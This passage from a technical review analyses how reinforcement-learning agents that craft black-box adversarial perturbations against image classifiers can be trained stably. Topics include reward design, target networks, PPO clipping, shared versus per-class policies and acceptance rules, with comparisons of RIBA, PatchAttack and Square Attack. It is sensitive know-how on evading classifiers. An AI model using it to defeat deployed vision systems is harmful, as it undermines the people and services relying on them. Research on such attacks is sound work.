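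But the new reward again depends on the level the agent has reached rather than on its progress at each step. On MNIST, the reward can reach 1 per step while the similarity stays above 0.80. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, receiving 1 at every step forever would give a discounted total of 100. The agent could in principle collect this by choosing actions that do nothing. It evidently didn't learn to do so, since it succeeded on all the MNIST test images.

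Ma and Feng also store images on which the attack failed and train on them again. In the second phase, they add images that the agent altered too visibly to this set. The agent therefore gets another chance to correct its estimates for difficult images, which it would not get if every episode used a new image.

On CIFAR-10, their agents succeeded on 99.5% of images against a ResNet-32 classifier and 99.7% against VGG-19. The per-class results give averages of 4.65 and 4.25 queries, while the accompanying text gives 4.70 and 6.03. These query counts are very low, but the experiments have no stated L-infinity or L2 limit, and the average similarity was only about 0.77 and 0.74.

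The autoencoder itself may cause some of the misclassifications. Every altered image passes through the decoder, and Ma and Feng don't report how often the classifier misclassifies a reconstruction whose code the agent hasn't changed. For two of the ten classes, the attack needed only about 2.1 queries on average against ResNet-32. The query counts also exclude training, during which the agent has to query the classifier at every step.

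### What target networks, double Q-learning and clipping prevent

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modern methods generally limit the damage done by the deadly triad rather than avoid it. A target network keeps an update from immediately raising its own target, but in the two-state example it only slows the growth. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) describes proofs that target networks can stabilise learning, but the proofs depend on further assumptions about the network or the task.

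Double Q-learning addresses the bias from taking the highest of many noisy estimates. The main network chooses the next action, and the target network evaluates it:

$$r+\gamma\,Q_{\bar w}\big(s',\arg\max_{a}Q_w(s',a)\big).$$

Suppose two blocks are both worth 5. The main network estimates 6 for the first and 5 for the second, while the target network estimates 4.8 and 5.5. An ordinary deep Q-network uses the target network's maximum, 5.5. Double Q-learning selects the first block because the main network's estimate for it is higher, then uses the target network's estimate for that block, 4.8.

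Double Q-learning removes only part of the bias, because the target network is an older copy of the main network and shares many of its errors. The estimate would be right on average if the two networks' errors were independent. Ma and Feng say they use double Q-learning, but they print the ordinary Q-learning formula, so it isn't clear which version they ran.

Some overestimation comes from a feedback loop rather than from random errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this "self-reinforcing trap" in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. When an action earns a positive reward $r$, the update also raises the estimate for the same action in the next, similar-looking state. The maximum then tends to select that action again, which raises the target further. If the agent keeps replaying the same step, the estimate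 can climb to $r/(1-\gamma)$. In the Atari game *Alien*, they found that the highest-valued next action was unusually often the one the agent had just taken.

Attack agents could be especially prone to this, since an image hardly changes from one step to the next. A progress reward of 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.99 could grow into a value estimate of 10, more than three times Ma and Feng's success bonus on CIFAR-10. Kulkarni's agent avoids this problem because its only positive reward comes on the last step, where there is no bootstrapping. A progress reward may therefore solve one problem and make another worse, although Chen and colleagues didn't test attack agents.

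PPO's clipping limits changes to the policy instead of the value estimates. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and let $A$ be the advantage, how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-c,1+c)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ within the stated range and $c$ is often 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 0.10, the agent gains nothing from raising it above 0.12 on that batch. For a bad action, it gains nothing from going below 0.08.

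Clipping thus reduces how much one lucky batch can change the policy, which should reduce sudden switches and early collapse. Probabilities can still move beyond the clipping range, because updates for other images can shift them through the shared weights. Clipping also doesn't correct a biased critic. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* that PPO has no general proof of convergence with neural networks and needs extensive tuning.

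### Normalisation without a target network

Gallici and colleagues stabilise Q-learning by changing the value network, mainly by adding layer normalisation. This subtracts the average from a hidden layer's outputs and divides them by their standard deviation, so the output vector has about the same magnitude for every state.

This would stop the growth in the two-state example, where B's estimate depended on the weight twice as strongly as A's. If the two lists have equal length and feed directly into the final weights, updating those weights for A can't raise B's estimate by more than it raises A's. At a discount factor of 0.9, A's target then rises at most 90% as much as A's estimate, so the error shrinks.

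With many states, normalisation alone may not be enough for learning to converge. Gallici and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large weights in their proof. The proof shows that learning converges without a target network or replay buffer if the normalised layer is wide enough and the learning rate falls appropriately. However, the final Q-values may still be wrong.

In experiments, their method converged on Baird's example, mostly because of the normalisation. They also built PQN, a Q-learning agent that collects experience from many copies of a task at once. On ten Atari games, it scored higher than PPO and trained in one hour instead of 2.5. Removing layer normalisation made it significantly worse. Adding a replay buffer of one million steps gave the same final performance but took about six times as long.

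An attack agent could use the same approach by attacking many images in parallel. But its queries may be more limited than its computing time, and without a large buffer it can't keep reusing the results of old queries. Gallici and colleagues tested the approach on games and other simulated tasks, so its benefit for attack agents is still a guess.

### Removal tests on attack agents

Ma and Feng tested their two-phase reward by training agents with only one of the two rewards. These are the results against ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, together with those at the end of the first phase:

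| Training | Success rate | SSIM | Mean queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First phase only | 95.9% | 0.715 | 11.41 |
| First reward throughout | 99.0% | 0.746 | 5.06 |
| Second reward throughout | 98.4% | 0.758 | 5.28 |
| Both phases | 99.5% | 0.765 | 4.65 |

Most of the 59% drop in queries between the first and last rows probably came from longer training, because an agent that kept the first reward throughout needed only 5.06 queries. Switching rewards accounts for the remaining 8%. That advantage varies by class. For one class, an agent trained with the second reward alone needed 5.39 queries, while one trained in both phases needed 11.94. Ma and Feng don't report results for several random seeds, so differences this small could be due to chance.

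The test also leaves the latent code, the stored failures and the target network in place, so it can't show what any of them contributes. Sarkar and colleagues varied the patch size and the noise settings but didn't remove RLAB's ability to restore patches. Krone and colleagues' test of the logarithmic reward is clearer, but it used a one-step agent. The case for using target networks, double Q-learning and layer normalisation in a multi-step attack agent still rests on theory and results from other tasks.

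## One policy for all classes or one for each class

In a targeted attack, a single value network has to fit many different goals as well as many different images. A researcher can make its task easier by training several policies, each on a narrower set of attacks. The table shows the possible divisions for a classifier with ten classes, and how many queries each policy gets from a training budget of 90,000:

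| Division | Number of policies | Training queries for each |
|---|---:|---:|
| One shared policy that doesn't receive the target class | 1 | 90,000 |
| One target-conditioned policy | 1 | 90,000 |
| One per target class | 10 | 9,000 |
| One per source class | 10 | 9,000 |
| One per source-target pair | 90 | 1,000 |
| One per image, for 1,000 images | 1,000 | 90 |

A target-conditioned policy receives the target class as part of its input, usually as ten numbers with a 1 for the target and a 0 for every other class. A per-target policy for "dog" only tries to get images of the other nine classes classified as dogs, so it doesn't need this input. A per-source policy for "cat" attacks only images of cats, but in a targeted attack it still needs the target class as an input.

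Untargeted attacks have no target class, so the choice is between one policy shared by all classes, a policy for each source class, and a policy for each image. Kulkarni trained a shared policy, while Krone and colleagues trained one for each image.

Training a per-image policy is itself the attack, so easy images leave more of the query budget for hard ones. Policies for one class or all classes need further queries after training to attack new images, but they can benefit from experience. The success rate of Domico and colleagues' agent rose by up to 13.2% during training, and this kind of gain is not available to per-image policies.

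### Two targets that conflict

The case for training a separate policy for each class depends on three premises: different target classes need conflicting actions, this conflict makes a shared network learn worse, and each class provides enough data to train its own policy.

A very small attack shows how the conflict could arise. The agent can raise or lower one pixel, the episode then ends, and half of the episodes have target A and half have target B. The rewards are:

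| Action | Target A | Target B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raise the pixel | +1 | −1 |
| Lower the pixel | −1 | +1 |

If the agent doesn't know the target, both actions have an average reward of 0. Its estimates will still differ slightly by chance. After 100 trials of each action, an estimate is typically off by about 0.1, so the agent might value raising the pixel at 0.06 and lowering it at −0.04. It would then raise the pixel every time, which always works for A and never for B.

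A few more episodes could reverse the order of the two actions' estimates. The success rate for each target would then jump between 0% and 100% while the overall rate stayed at 50%, so a plot of only the overall rate would not show the change. More training brings both estimates closer to zero, but the two actions remain equally good.

Separate policies solve the problem. The policy for A always receives +1 for raising the pixel and −1 for lowering it, and the policy for B learns from the opposite rewards.

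Giving a shared policy the target class can also solve it, but only if the network can combine the target with the action. Consider a critic that adds one number for the action to another for the target:

$$Q(a,t)=u(a)+v(t).$$

To fit the two successful cases, this critic would need $u(\text{raise})+v(A)=1$ and $u(\text{lower})+v(B)=1$, so the four numbers would have to add up to 2, but to fit the two failures, they would have to add up to −2. Outputting 0 in every case minimizes its squared error, so it does no better than a critic that isn't given the target.

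A critic that multiplies the two inputs has no such difficulty. Write $a=1$ for raising the pixel and $a=-1$ for lowering it, and $t=1$ for A and $t=-1$ for B. The correct value is then $a\times t$. A neural network can compute this with just two hidden units:

$$Q(a,t)=\max(0,\,a+t)+\max(0,\,-a-t)-1.$$

If the action suits the target, one of the two maxima is 2 and the result is 1. Otherwise both are 0 and the result is −1.

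This example is even easier for a deep Q-network like Kulkarni's, which has a separate output for each action. With the target as an extra input, it could output $t$ for raising the pixel and $-t$ for lowering it without any hidden units. The additive critic's problem arises when the action is an input, as it is in most off-policy actor-critic methods. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' critic also takes the action as an input, but its two hidden layers of 512 units are more than enough to represent such a combination of action and target.

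### How shared training can hurt or help

A network that can represent the right values for every target may still have trouble learning them, because training on one target can interfere with what it has learned about another.

The agent that doesn't know the target has a single estimate, $q$, for raising the pixel. The squared error is $(q-1)^2$ for target A and $(q+1)^2$ for target B. At $q=0$, an update for A raises the estimate by as much as an update for B lowers it. Researchers call this a gradient conflict, meaning that a small step that reduces the error on one task increases it on the other.

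If the agent trains on one target at a time, its updates for each target overwrite what it learned for the previous one. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten updates for A raise the estimate from 0 to 0.65. Ten updates for B then lower it to −0.42.

Now let the critic be $Q=w\,a\,t$, with one trainable weight $w$. The squared error is $(w-1)^2$ for both targets, so an update for A improves the estimates for B by the same amount, even though the targets still need opposite actions. Whether two targets interfere therefore depends on the network as well as on the attack.

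A shared network can also have a separate output layer, or output head, for each target. The lower layers learn features that all the targets use, and each head turns those features into Q-values for its own target. On MNIST, a version of Kulkarni's agent with ten heads would have 1,960 outputs instead of 196. The heads would resolve the conflict in the pixel example, but updates for different targets could still conflict in the shared layers.

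Differences in reward size can also cause interference. Suppose the returns are around 20 for one target and around 1 for another, and the network's estimates are off by 10% for both. The squared errors are then 4 and 0.01, so training would concentrate almost entirely on the first target. Separate networks avoid this, but so does dividing each target's rewards by their typical size. This scaling doesn't change which actions are best, because the target stays the same throughout an episode.

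### Do different targets need different perturbations?

A classifier gives an image only one label, so no single perturbation can get the same cat image labeled as both a dog and a ship. But an agent that attacks in several steps may still be able to use some of the same changes for both targets, which conflict only when a change helps one at the expense of the other. For example, if the raw scores for cat, dog and ship are 5, 2 and 1, lowering the cat score by 2 helps with either target.

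A single perturbation can even send many images to many different classes. *Multi-attacks* (2023) assigns a target class to each image in a collection and searches for one perturbation that produces all of these labels. It uses the classifier's gradients to reduce the average error across the collection. However, the method fits the perturbation to images it already has, while a trained attack agent has to work on new ones.

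Other work suggests that perturbations that carry over to new images depend heavily on the target. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained a generator, a neural network that takes an image and a target class and outputs a perturbation in one pass. When they amplified the perturbations to the full brightness range and fed them to a classifier without the original photograph, the classifier could recognise the target class with high confidence.

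That supports the premise that different targets need different perturbations. It also suggests that ninety policies would be wasteful, since much of what makes a classifier label a cat as a dog may also make it label a ship as a dog. But Yang, Dong and colleagues wanted perturbations that also fool classifiers they hadn't trained against, and that aim may favour recognisable patterns. An agent that attacks a single classifier could rely more on weaknesses specific to each image.

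The case for a separate policy for each class is weaker for untargeted attacks, because any wrong class counts as a success. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single perturbation that fools a classifier on most images. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that one such perturbation cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.9% to 20.9%. They also computed a separate perturbation for each source class, which cut accuracy to around 10% or lower in every class.

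Much of the advantage of separate policies seems to come from birds, the only class on which the shared perturbation did not lower accuracy. If the classifier still recognised about 90% of the birds, they account for 9 of the 20.9 percentage points of accuracy that remained, and accuracy on the other nine classes averaged about 13%.

Benz and colleagues note that universal perturbations tend to contain the features of a particular class. This one may have pushed images towards "bird", which causes a misclassification unless the image already shows a bird. A shared policy that sees the image could learn to treat birds differently without a separate network for each of the ten classes.

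The class-wise perturbations also fooled the classifier very effectively on other classes. So the source classes don't conflict the way the two targets in the pixel example do, where the right action for one target was always wrong for the other.

Benz and colleagues add that an attacker can't use class-wise perturbations in practice, because the true class of a new image is unknown. This is less of a problem for an attack agent, which can query the classifier once with the unchanged image and choose the policy for the predicted class.

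### Evidence of interference from attack generators

The most direct comparisons between shared and separate attackers come from generators, which researchers train with the gradients of a classifier they have full access to. Generators therefore don't have to explore or bootstrap, but they still have to learn perturbations for many targets, so they are useful for judging interference between targets.

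Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Flow*, compared shared and single-target versions of their own generator and of an earlier one called CGNC. They trained the generators against Inception-v3 and tested them on that classifier and six others. The perturbations had an L-infinity limit of 16/255, and the success rates are averages over eight ImageNet target classes:

| Generator and tested classifier | One generator for all targets | One per target |
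|---|---:|---:|
| CGNC, Inception-v3 | 96.03% | 98.84% |
| CGNC, six other classifiers | 52.80% | 70.00% |
| Dual-Flow, Inception-v3 | 90.08% | 91.41% |
| Dual-Flow, six other classifiers | 73.96% | 76.79% |

The separate generators did better in every row, as expected if classes interfere with each other when they share a generator. The results on Inception-v3 are more relevant to an attack agent, because the agent queries the classifier it is trying to fool. The advantage there was only 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points. On the other classifiers it was 17.2 points for CGNC but 2.8 for Dual-Flow, so how much sharing a generator hurts performance depends heavily on the generator's design.

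The separate generators may also have benefited from having more weights in total. Eight targets require eight networks, and the comparison doesn't show how a single network of the same combined size would perform.

An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) trained shared and single-target generators against a CIFAR-10 classifier for the same number of iterations, then tested both on the single-target generator's target class. Against VGG-16, a classifier not used in training, the shared generator succeeded on 67.69% of images and the single-target one on 58.71%. The shared generator also did better against the other classifiers not used in training.

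This is surprising because the shared generator was trained much less on each target. It received a random target for every training image, so only about a tenth of its training involved the target used in the test. Han and colleagues conjecture that competition between targets makes the network learn more general features. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, since they didn't measure the features.

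Han and colleagues also tried two ways of giving the network the target. The first appends the target to the image features as extra inputs, which later layers combine. The second multiplies each group of features by a number that depends on the target, which builds in the kind of interaction that the additive critic lacked. When trained on all ten CIFAR-10 targets, the first version fooled VGG-16 on 99.14% of attempts and the second on 99.50%. On ImageNet, the figures were 99.22% and 99.13%. One network could therefore handle many targets with either method.

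Yang, Dong and colleagues found interference mainly between similar targets. They measured similarity by comparing a classifier's last-layer weights for each class. A shared generator learned less well when its target classes were similar than when they were varied, which the researchers attribute to "mutual influence" between the targets. This differs from the pixel example, which would suggest that opposite targets interfere most. Similar targets may be difficult because the generator has to produce slightly different perturbations from almost the same features, although the researchers don't test this explanation.

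They also found that one generator became less effective as the number of classes grew. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they train about 10 to 20 generators, each on a group of targets chosen to differ from one another. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes this as a response to the difficulty of learning all target classes with a single generator. If attack agents behave the same way, a researcher splitting a large set of targets should put similar classes, such as cats and dogs, in different groups.

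Interference may well be worse for an attack agent than for the generators in these experiments, but there is no comparable measurement for agents. A generator receives a gradient for every pixel from every training image, so it quickly learns how a perturbation should change for a different target. A reinforcement learning agent has to infer this from rewards, and errors for one target can spread to others through bootstrapping.

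### Does each class have enough data?

Training a separate policy for each class also divides the training data among them. With Kulkarni's smallest change on MNIST, random choice fooled the classifier on 0.6% of images. A budget of 90,000 queries allows about 6,000 episodes of fifteen steps. At that rate, a shared untargeted agent acting at random would succeed in about 36 of them on average.

Targeted successes would be much rarer. If those 36 label changes were spread evenly over the nine possible wrong classes, the label would change to a randomly chosen target in only about four of the 6,000 episodes. A single target-conditioned policy could learn from all four. Ten per-target policies would average 0.4 successes each, so about two thirds of them would start with none. With a separate policy for each of the ninety source-target pairs, about 86 would have none.

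Rewarding progress would reduce this shortage, because agents could learn from unsuccessful episodes. But each class's policy would still have fewer examples than a shared policy to learn which changes help.

The program can get more training data from the same queries if the classifier returns the scores of all classes. Suppose the target was 4 but the classifier output 7. The attack failed, but the same steps would have succeeded if the target had been 7. The program can calculate the rewards for target 7 and store the steps again with that label. This technique, called relabelling, is common in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where an agent receives its goal as an input.

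Relabelling would turn all roughly 36 label changes into successes for some target. It would also work with separate policies, because the program could store every step in a shared buffer and calculate its reward for each policy. The training budget would then not have to be split ten ways.

However, relabelling requires an off-policy method, and most of the steps would come from attacks with other targets, which moves the training data further from what the policy itself would do. This strengthens the off-policy element of the deadly triad. The program also has to change where episodes end, because an output of 7 ends an attack with target 7 but not one with target 4. And relabelling can't create more data for a per-source policy, since querying the classifier with an altered image of a cat doesn't reveal how it would respond to an altered image of a ship.

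Han and colleagues' ImageNet experiments show that a shared attacker may need little training on each target when it has access to gradients. Their shared generator trained for 280,000 iterations of 32 images each, or about 9,000 images per target. A single-target generator trained on 3.84 million images, about 430 times as many. The shared generator still fooled the classifiers it trained against in more than 98% of attempts.

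Training a separate generator for each of the 1,000 targets would take 120 million iterations, and the generators would have about 7.8 billion weights in total, compared with 8.6 to 10.7 million for the shared versions. Separate policies are much more practical for ten classes, but the number of source-target pairs grows quickly with the number of classes, reaching 999,000 for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

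### PatchAttack: class knowledge in the actions

An attacker can also build its knowledge of each class into the available actions, so that the policy doesn't have to learn it. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) does this by pasting textured squares onto ImageNet pictures. The squares are clearly visible, and the attack limits how much of the picture they cover instead of how much each pixel changes.

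They built a dictionary with 30 textures for each of the 1,000 classes. They used VGG-19, a standard image classifier, to summarise which visual features occur together in each class's training pictures, leaving out regions that mattered little to VGG-19's answer. They then sorted each class's summaries into 30 groups and generated one texture from the centre of each group. This required training pictures and access to VGG-19, but no queries to the attacked classifier.

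For each square, the agent chooses where to put it in the picture, which of the target's 30 textures to use, and where in that texture to cut the square from. "Use texture 7" therefore selects a lionfish texture when the target is "lionfish" and a leopard texture when it is "leopard".

The same idea would remove the conflict from the pixel example. If the actions were "move the pixel towards the target" and "move it away from the target", the first would earn +1 for both A and B. A shared policy could then learn the right action without knowing the target.

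PatchAttack, however, trains separate agents for each image instead of using a shared policy. The first agent learns to place one square. If the attack hasn't succeeded, the program trains another agent to add a square to the altered image, and repeats this until the attack succeeds or reaches a maximum number of squares. Training separately for each image avoids interference between images. The agents also avoid bootstrapping, because they learn from the reward for a complete set of choices and don't estimate the value of later states.

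The dictionary made targeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeed much more often and with fewer queries. With plain coloured rectangles, the classifier output the target class for 25.9% of images, and the attack used 28,361 queries on average. With up to ten textured squares, each covering 4% of the picture, the success rate was 99.7% and the average was 8,643 queries.

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues also replaced the agents with random sampling that could use the same textures. It succeeded on 99.8% of images but needed 14,345 queries. Nearly all of the improvement in success therefore came from the textures. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of queries by about 40%, and by about 68% in untargeted attacks with up to four squares.

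Class-specific actions help only if they work on the attacked classifier. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues built an alternative dictionary by using VGG-19's gradients to compute an adversarial patch for each class. These patches made VGG-19 predict the target class for 98.2% of images, but they succeeded for no more than 1.7% of images on four other classifiers. An attack agent with an unsuitable dictionary would have no good actions to learn, whether it used one policy for all classes or one for each class.

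### What separate policies could fix in an attack agent

Ma and Feng use one network per class. Their attack is untargeted, so the class must be the source class. Their ablations didn't include a shared network, so the results don't show whether separate networks help.

AutoAttacker's results don't settle the question for targeted attacks either, because each digit always had the same target. The shared policy could have inferred the target from the digit without using the extra input.

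There seems to be no published comparison of shared and per-class attack agents with the same total number of queries. Any benefit from separate policies is inferred from how interference works and from mixed results with generators. The inference is strongest for targeted attacks in which the shared policy can't see the target, but adding the target to the policy's input is a simpler remedy to try first.

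Separate policies would not remove the other causes of instability. Value estimates can still diverge or be too high even when all images share the same source and target class, and images within a class can differ greatly in how hard they are to attack.

Training a separate policy for each class could make some problems worse. A policy with a single target is likely to produce less varied actions, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suspected that their actor and critic got stuck because the actions lacked variety. Each policy would also have fewer queries to correct an overestimate of an action's value.

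Training more policies also makes it more likely that at least one will fail. If 1% of training runs collapse, as in Matheron and colleagues' simple test, the chance of at least one collapse is about 10% with ten policies and about 60% with ninety. Each failure would affect only one class or pair, whereas a collapsed shared policy could fail on all of them, so the average damage might be the same. But a researcher would have to check every policy's success rate to find the failures.

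A fair test for targeted attacks would compare one target-conditioned policy with ten per-target policies, using the same total number of queries and about the same total number of weights. Both would have access to relabelled steps, and training would be repeated with several random seeds. For source classes, the test would also include ten policies that each train on a random tenth of the images. If those did as well as the per-source policies, the benefit would come from using ten networks rather than from separating the classes.

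## What greedy action selection does and does not stabilise

Splitting the work among several policies doesn't change how each agent picks its actions. Researchers also try to steady attack agents by making them greedy, but they use the word for at least four practices. Each removes a different source of instability:

| Practice | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the highest Q-value after training | Random actions during the attack | The Q-values may be wrong |
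| Taking the highest Q-value during training, with little exploration | Most of the difference between the agent's behaviour and the policy it learns about | The agent may never try the best action |
| Learning immediate reward only | Bootstrapping | The agent ignores what a change makes possible later |
| Keeping a change only if it lowers the margin (an acceptance rule) | Backward steps within an attack | The search can reach a dead end |

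A Q-value includes later rewards, so the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value, may make things worse at first. By contrast, a one-step agent or an acceptance rule scores a change only by its immediate effect.

### Taking the highest Q-value after training

Turning off exploration after training makes an agent's attacks more consistent. If an agent with 196 blocks to choose from still used an epsilon of 0.1, it would take the greedy action on about 90% of steps, but only 21% of fifteen-step episodes would be greedy throughout. The rest would contain at least one change that the agent didn't rank highest.

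Against a deterministic classifier, a greedy agent attacks the same image in the same way every time. This makes its success rate easier to measure, but a failed attack will fail again if repeated. If an agent instead samples its actions from a learned distribution and has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time, though it would use more queries.

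None of this affects training. If the network overestimates a useless block, the greedy agent will choose that block reliably. The agent's behaviour can also differ a lot between two saved versions of the network, because a tiny update can reverse the order of two close Q-values.

Greedy evaluation can also leave the agent stuck when the program uses an acceptance rule. When the program rejects a change, the image and the classifier's output stay the same. If nothing else in the agent's state changes, a deterministic agent will keep proposing the same change, and the program will keep rejecting it, until the query budget runs out. To get out of this loop, the agent needs some randomness or an input that changes after a rejection, such as the number of steps left.

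### Acting greedily during training

During training, greedy actions help the agent correct overestimates but not underestimates. Suppose block A is worth 5 and block B is worth 8, but the agent estimates them at 6 and 4. The agent tries A, and its estimate for A falls towards 5. That is still more than 4, so the agent keeps choosing A and never finds out that B is better. If it had overestimated B, it would have tried B and learned its real value.

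Greedy action selection makes training more stable. An agent that usually takes the action with the highest Q-value soon observes the result, so it can check the estimates used in its training targets. This makes learning less off-policy, which is one part of the deadly triad.

But greedy selection can greatly reduce exploration when there are many actions. At an epsilon of 0.1, an agent with 196 blocks tries any particular non-greedy block about once in 1,960 steps, or once in 131 full-length episodes. A replay buffer of 1,000 steps would have only about a 40% chance of containing that choice.

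Kulkarni's agent may have trained greedily on almost half of its images. Unless something stopped its epsilon from falling, exploration ended after 2,700 of the 5,000 images. The switching that Schaul and colleagues measured in Atari agents could have supplied some variety after that. Kulkarni doesn't compare this schedule with a slower one.

The clearest evidence on exploration in an attack agent is the target entropy test by Krone and colleagues, in which more exploration cut the average number of queries from 306 to 107. Random perturbations at the start mattered much less. The average was 110 queries with one random perturbation, 107 with five and 115 with twenty. Each random perturbation uses a query, so the agent needed about 109 further queries after one and 95 after twenty. Going from one to five saved slightly more queries than it added, but using ten or twenty did not. This agent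 seems to need exploration throughout the attack more than it needs a varied start.

### A one-step agent for each image

RIBA, the attack by Krone and colleagues, is the best example of learning immediate reward only. In each one-step episode, the agent tries a complete perturbation instead of building one up gradually. The actor stores a mean and a spread for each value and draws perturbations from the resulting distribution. The critic has one hidden layer of six units and about 18,000 weights, compared with about 8 million in Kulkarni's CIFAR-10 agent.

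The critic learns to predict the reward $r$ of a perturbation $\delta$ by minimising

$$\big(Q_\theta(\delta)-r\big)^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the critic's weights. Unlike the Q-learning target, this target contains no estimate of a later value, because nothing follows the only step.

That is why the agent doesn't need a target network. Suppose a perturbation earned a reward of −0.69. The attacked classifier doesn't change, so the training target for that perturbation is still −0.69 after another 1,000 queries, however much the critic's weights have changed. In a multi-step agent, the target for the same stored step would change whenever the network's later estimates changed, and a target network would slow those changes.

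Old steps in the replay buffer also remain correct, even though an earlier version of the actor produced them. The critic does ordinary supervised learning with fixed labels, so a falling loss means its predictions are getting more accurate, at least for the perturbations the agent has tried. The actor can still exploit the critic's errors on other perturbations, but those errors no longer affect the next training target.

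A one-step agent depends heavily on how informative its reward is, because it can't learn from anything that happens later. With Kulkarni's reward, every failed perturbation would earn the same −0.1. An agent trained separately on each image stops at its first success, so it would have no differing rewards to learn from and would search at random. Krone and colleagues' reward varies with the classifier's scores, and removing its logarithm raised the average number of queries from 107 to 579.

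Against Square Attack, the results depend on the classifier:

| Attacked classifier | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |
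| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |

On CIFAR-10, the agent used 27% fewer queries on average than Square Attack. But Krone and colleagues tuned the agent's settings on the same CIFAR-10 classifier and kept almost all of them for ImageNet, while they ran Square Attack with its published settings. Some of the CIFAR-10 advantage may therefore come from tuning.

Square Attack's first perturbation is a pattern of vertical stripes one pixel wide, which gives it an early advantage on Inception-v3. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the stripes because convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, are especially sensitive to them. Krone and colleagues suggest that the stripes work less well on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The medians fit this explanation, since their agent was quicker than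 Square Attack on a typical image. But Square Attack still had a much lower average, so the agent must have been very slow on some images.

The pattern is the opposite on Inception-v3, where the agent averaged 2,069 queries on the hardest 5% of images and Square Attack averaged 2,779. Subtracting those images from the overall averages leaves about 143 queries for the agent and 86 for Square Attack on the other 95%. Learning seems to help on images that take enough queries for the agent to learn something.

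One-step episodes also let the agent test several perturbations at once, because no perturbation depends on the result of another. With eight per batch, the agent needed 24 batches on average instead of 107 single queries. Those batches contain up to 192 queries, so batching saves time but costs more if a service charges per image.

### Two changes that only work together

An agent that changes one pixel at a time can fail if it selects actions greedily. Suppose it is allowed two changes and the margin starts at 1.0. The attack succeeds if the margin falls below zero.

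| Changed pixels | Margin |
|---|---:|
| None | 1.0 |
| Pixel 1 | 1.2 |
| Pixel 2 | 1.1 |
| Pixel 3 | 0.9 |
| Pixels 1 and 2 | −0.5 |
| Pixel 3 and any other | 0.9 or more |

If the reward for each change is the amount by which the margin falls, an agent that learns only immediate reward will value the three possible first moves at −0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. It changes pixel 3, finds no further improvement, and stops with the margin at 0.9.

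A planner that knows the correct values would do better. At a discount factor of 0.9, starting with pixel 1 is worth

$$-0.2+0.9\times\big(1.2-(-0.5)\big)=1.33.$$

Starting with pixel 2 has a value of $-0.1+0.9\times 1.6=1.34$, and starting with pixel 3 has a value of 0.1. The planner's greedy action is therefore pixel 2, and the attack succeeds on the next step.

Adding an acceptance rule would make the planner fail too. The program would reject pixel 2 because changing it would raise the margin to 1.1. If a rejected proposal uses up a step, the agent could then change only pixel 3, so starting with pixel 2 would be worth $0.9\times 0.1=0.09$. Starting with pixel 3 is worth 0.1, so even perfect Q-values would now lead to the failed attack, because the rule has removed the successful route from the task.

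An agent like Krone and colleagues' wouldn't have this problem, although it also learns only the immediate reward. It chooses the whole perturbation at once, so it can change pixels 1 and 2 in the same action and receive a reward of 1.5. Whether one-step learning is short-sighted depends on how much of the perturbation a single action covers.

This example takes little foresight to solve, since the planner chooses pixel 2 over pixel 3 at any discount factor above 0.125. In the two-state example of divergence, the weight grew only at discount factors above 0.5. A multi-step agent with a discount factor of, say, 0.3 might therefore find some useful pairs of changes with less risk of diverging values. Nobody seems to have tested this compromise on an attack agent, and combinations that help only after many steps would need a higher discount factor.

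### What an acceptance rule can guarantee

Square Attack shows how well an acceptance rule can work without learning. Its random squares get smaller as the attack goes on. Each square changes many neighbouring pixels at once, so the attack can find some combinations that a pixel-by-pixel search would miss.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a convergence result for a variant of this search. If the function is smooth, the perturbation has no size limit and the random changes are suitably varied, the search reaches points where the gradient is as close to zero as desired. At such a point, tiny changes have almost no effect on the margin, but the classifier may still give the right answer. They acknowledge that one of the proof's assumptions doesn't directly hold for the changes their L-infinity attack uses.

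The rule prevents backward steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the accepted steps are good. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out this weakness in SimBA, another random search with an acceptance rule. Each SimBA change is orthogonal to all the others, so no later change can undo a poor one, but Square Attack can place a new square over an old one. In Krone and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, SimBA needed 233 queries on average and Square Attack needed 147, though the attacks also differ in other ways.

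### Domico and colleagues' agents

Domico and colleagues combine an acceptance rule with a learned policy. In the revised version of their paper, the agent chooses five of the image's 3,072 values at each step and changes each by at most 0.05. Its input is the current image, the source class and the classifier's outputs.

Two kinds of agent were trained with PPO. RL Max Loss has a fixed L2 limit on the perturbation, usually 0.3. The program shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the limit, makes one query, and keeps the new image only if the margin has fallen. The reward is the fall in the margin. RL Min Norm has no fixed limit, and its acceptance rule and reward both take the size of the perturbation into account.

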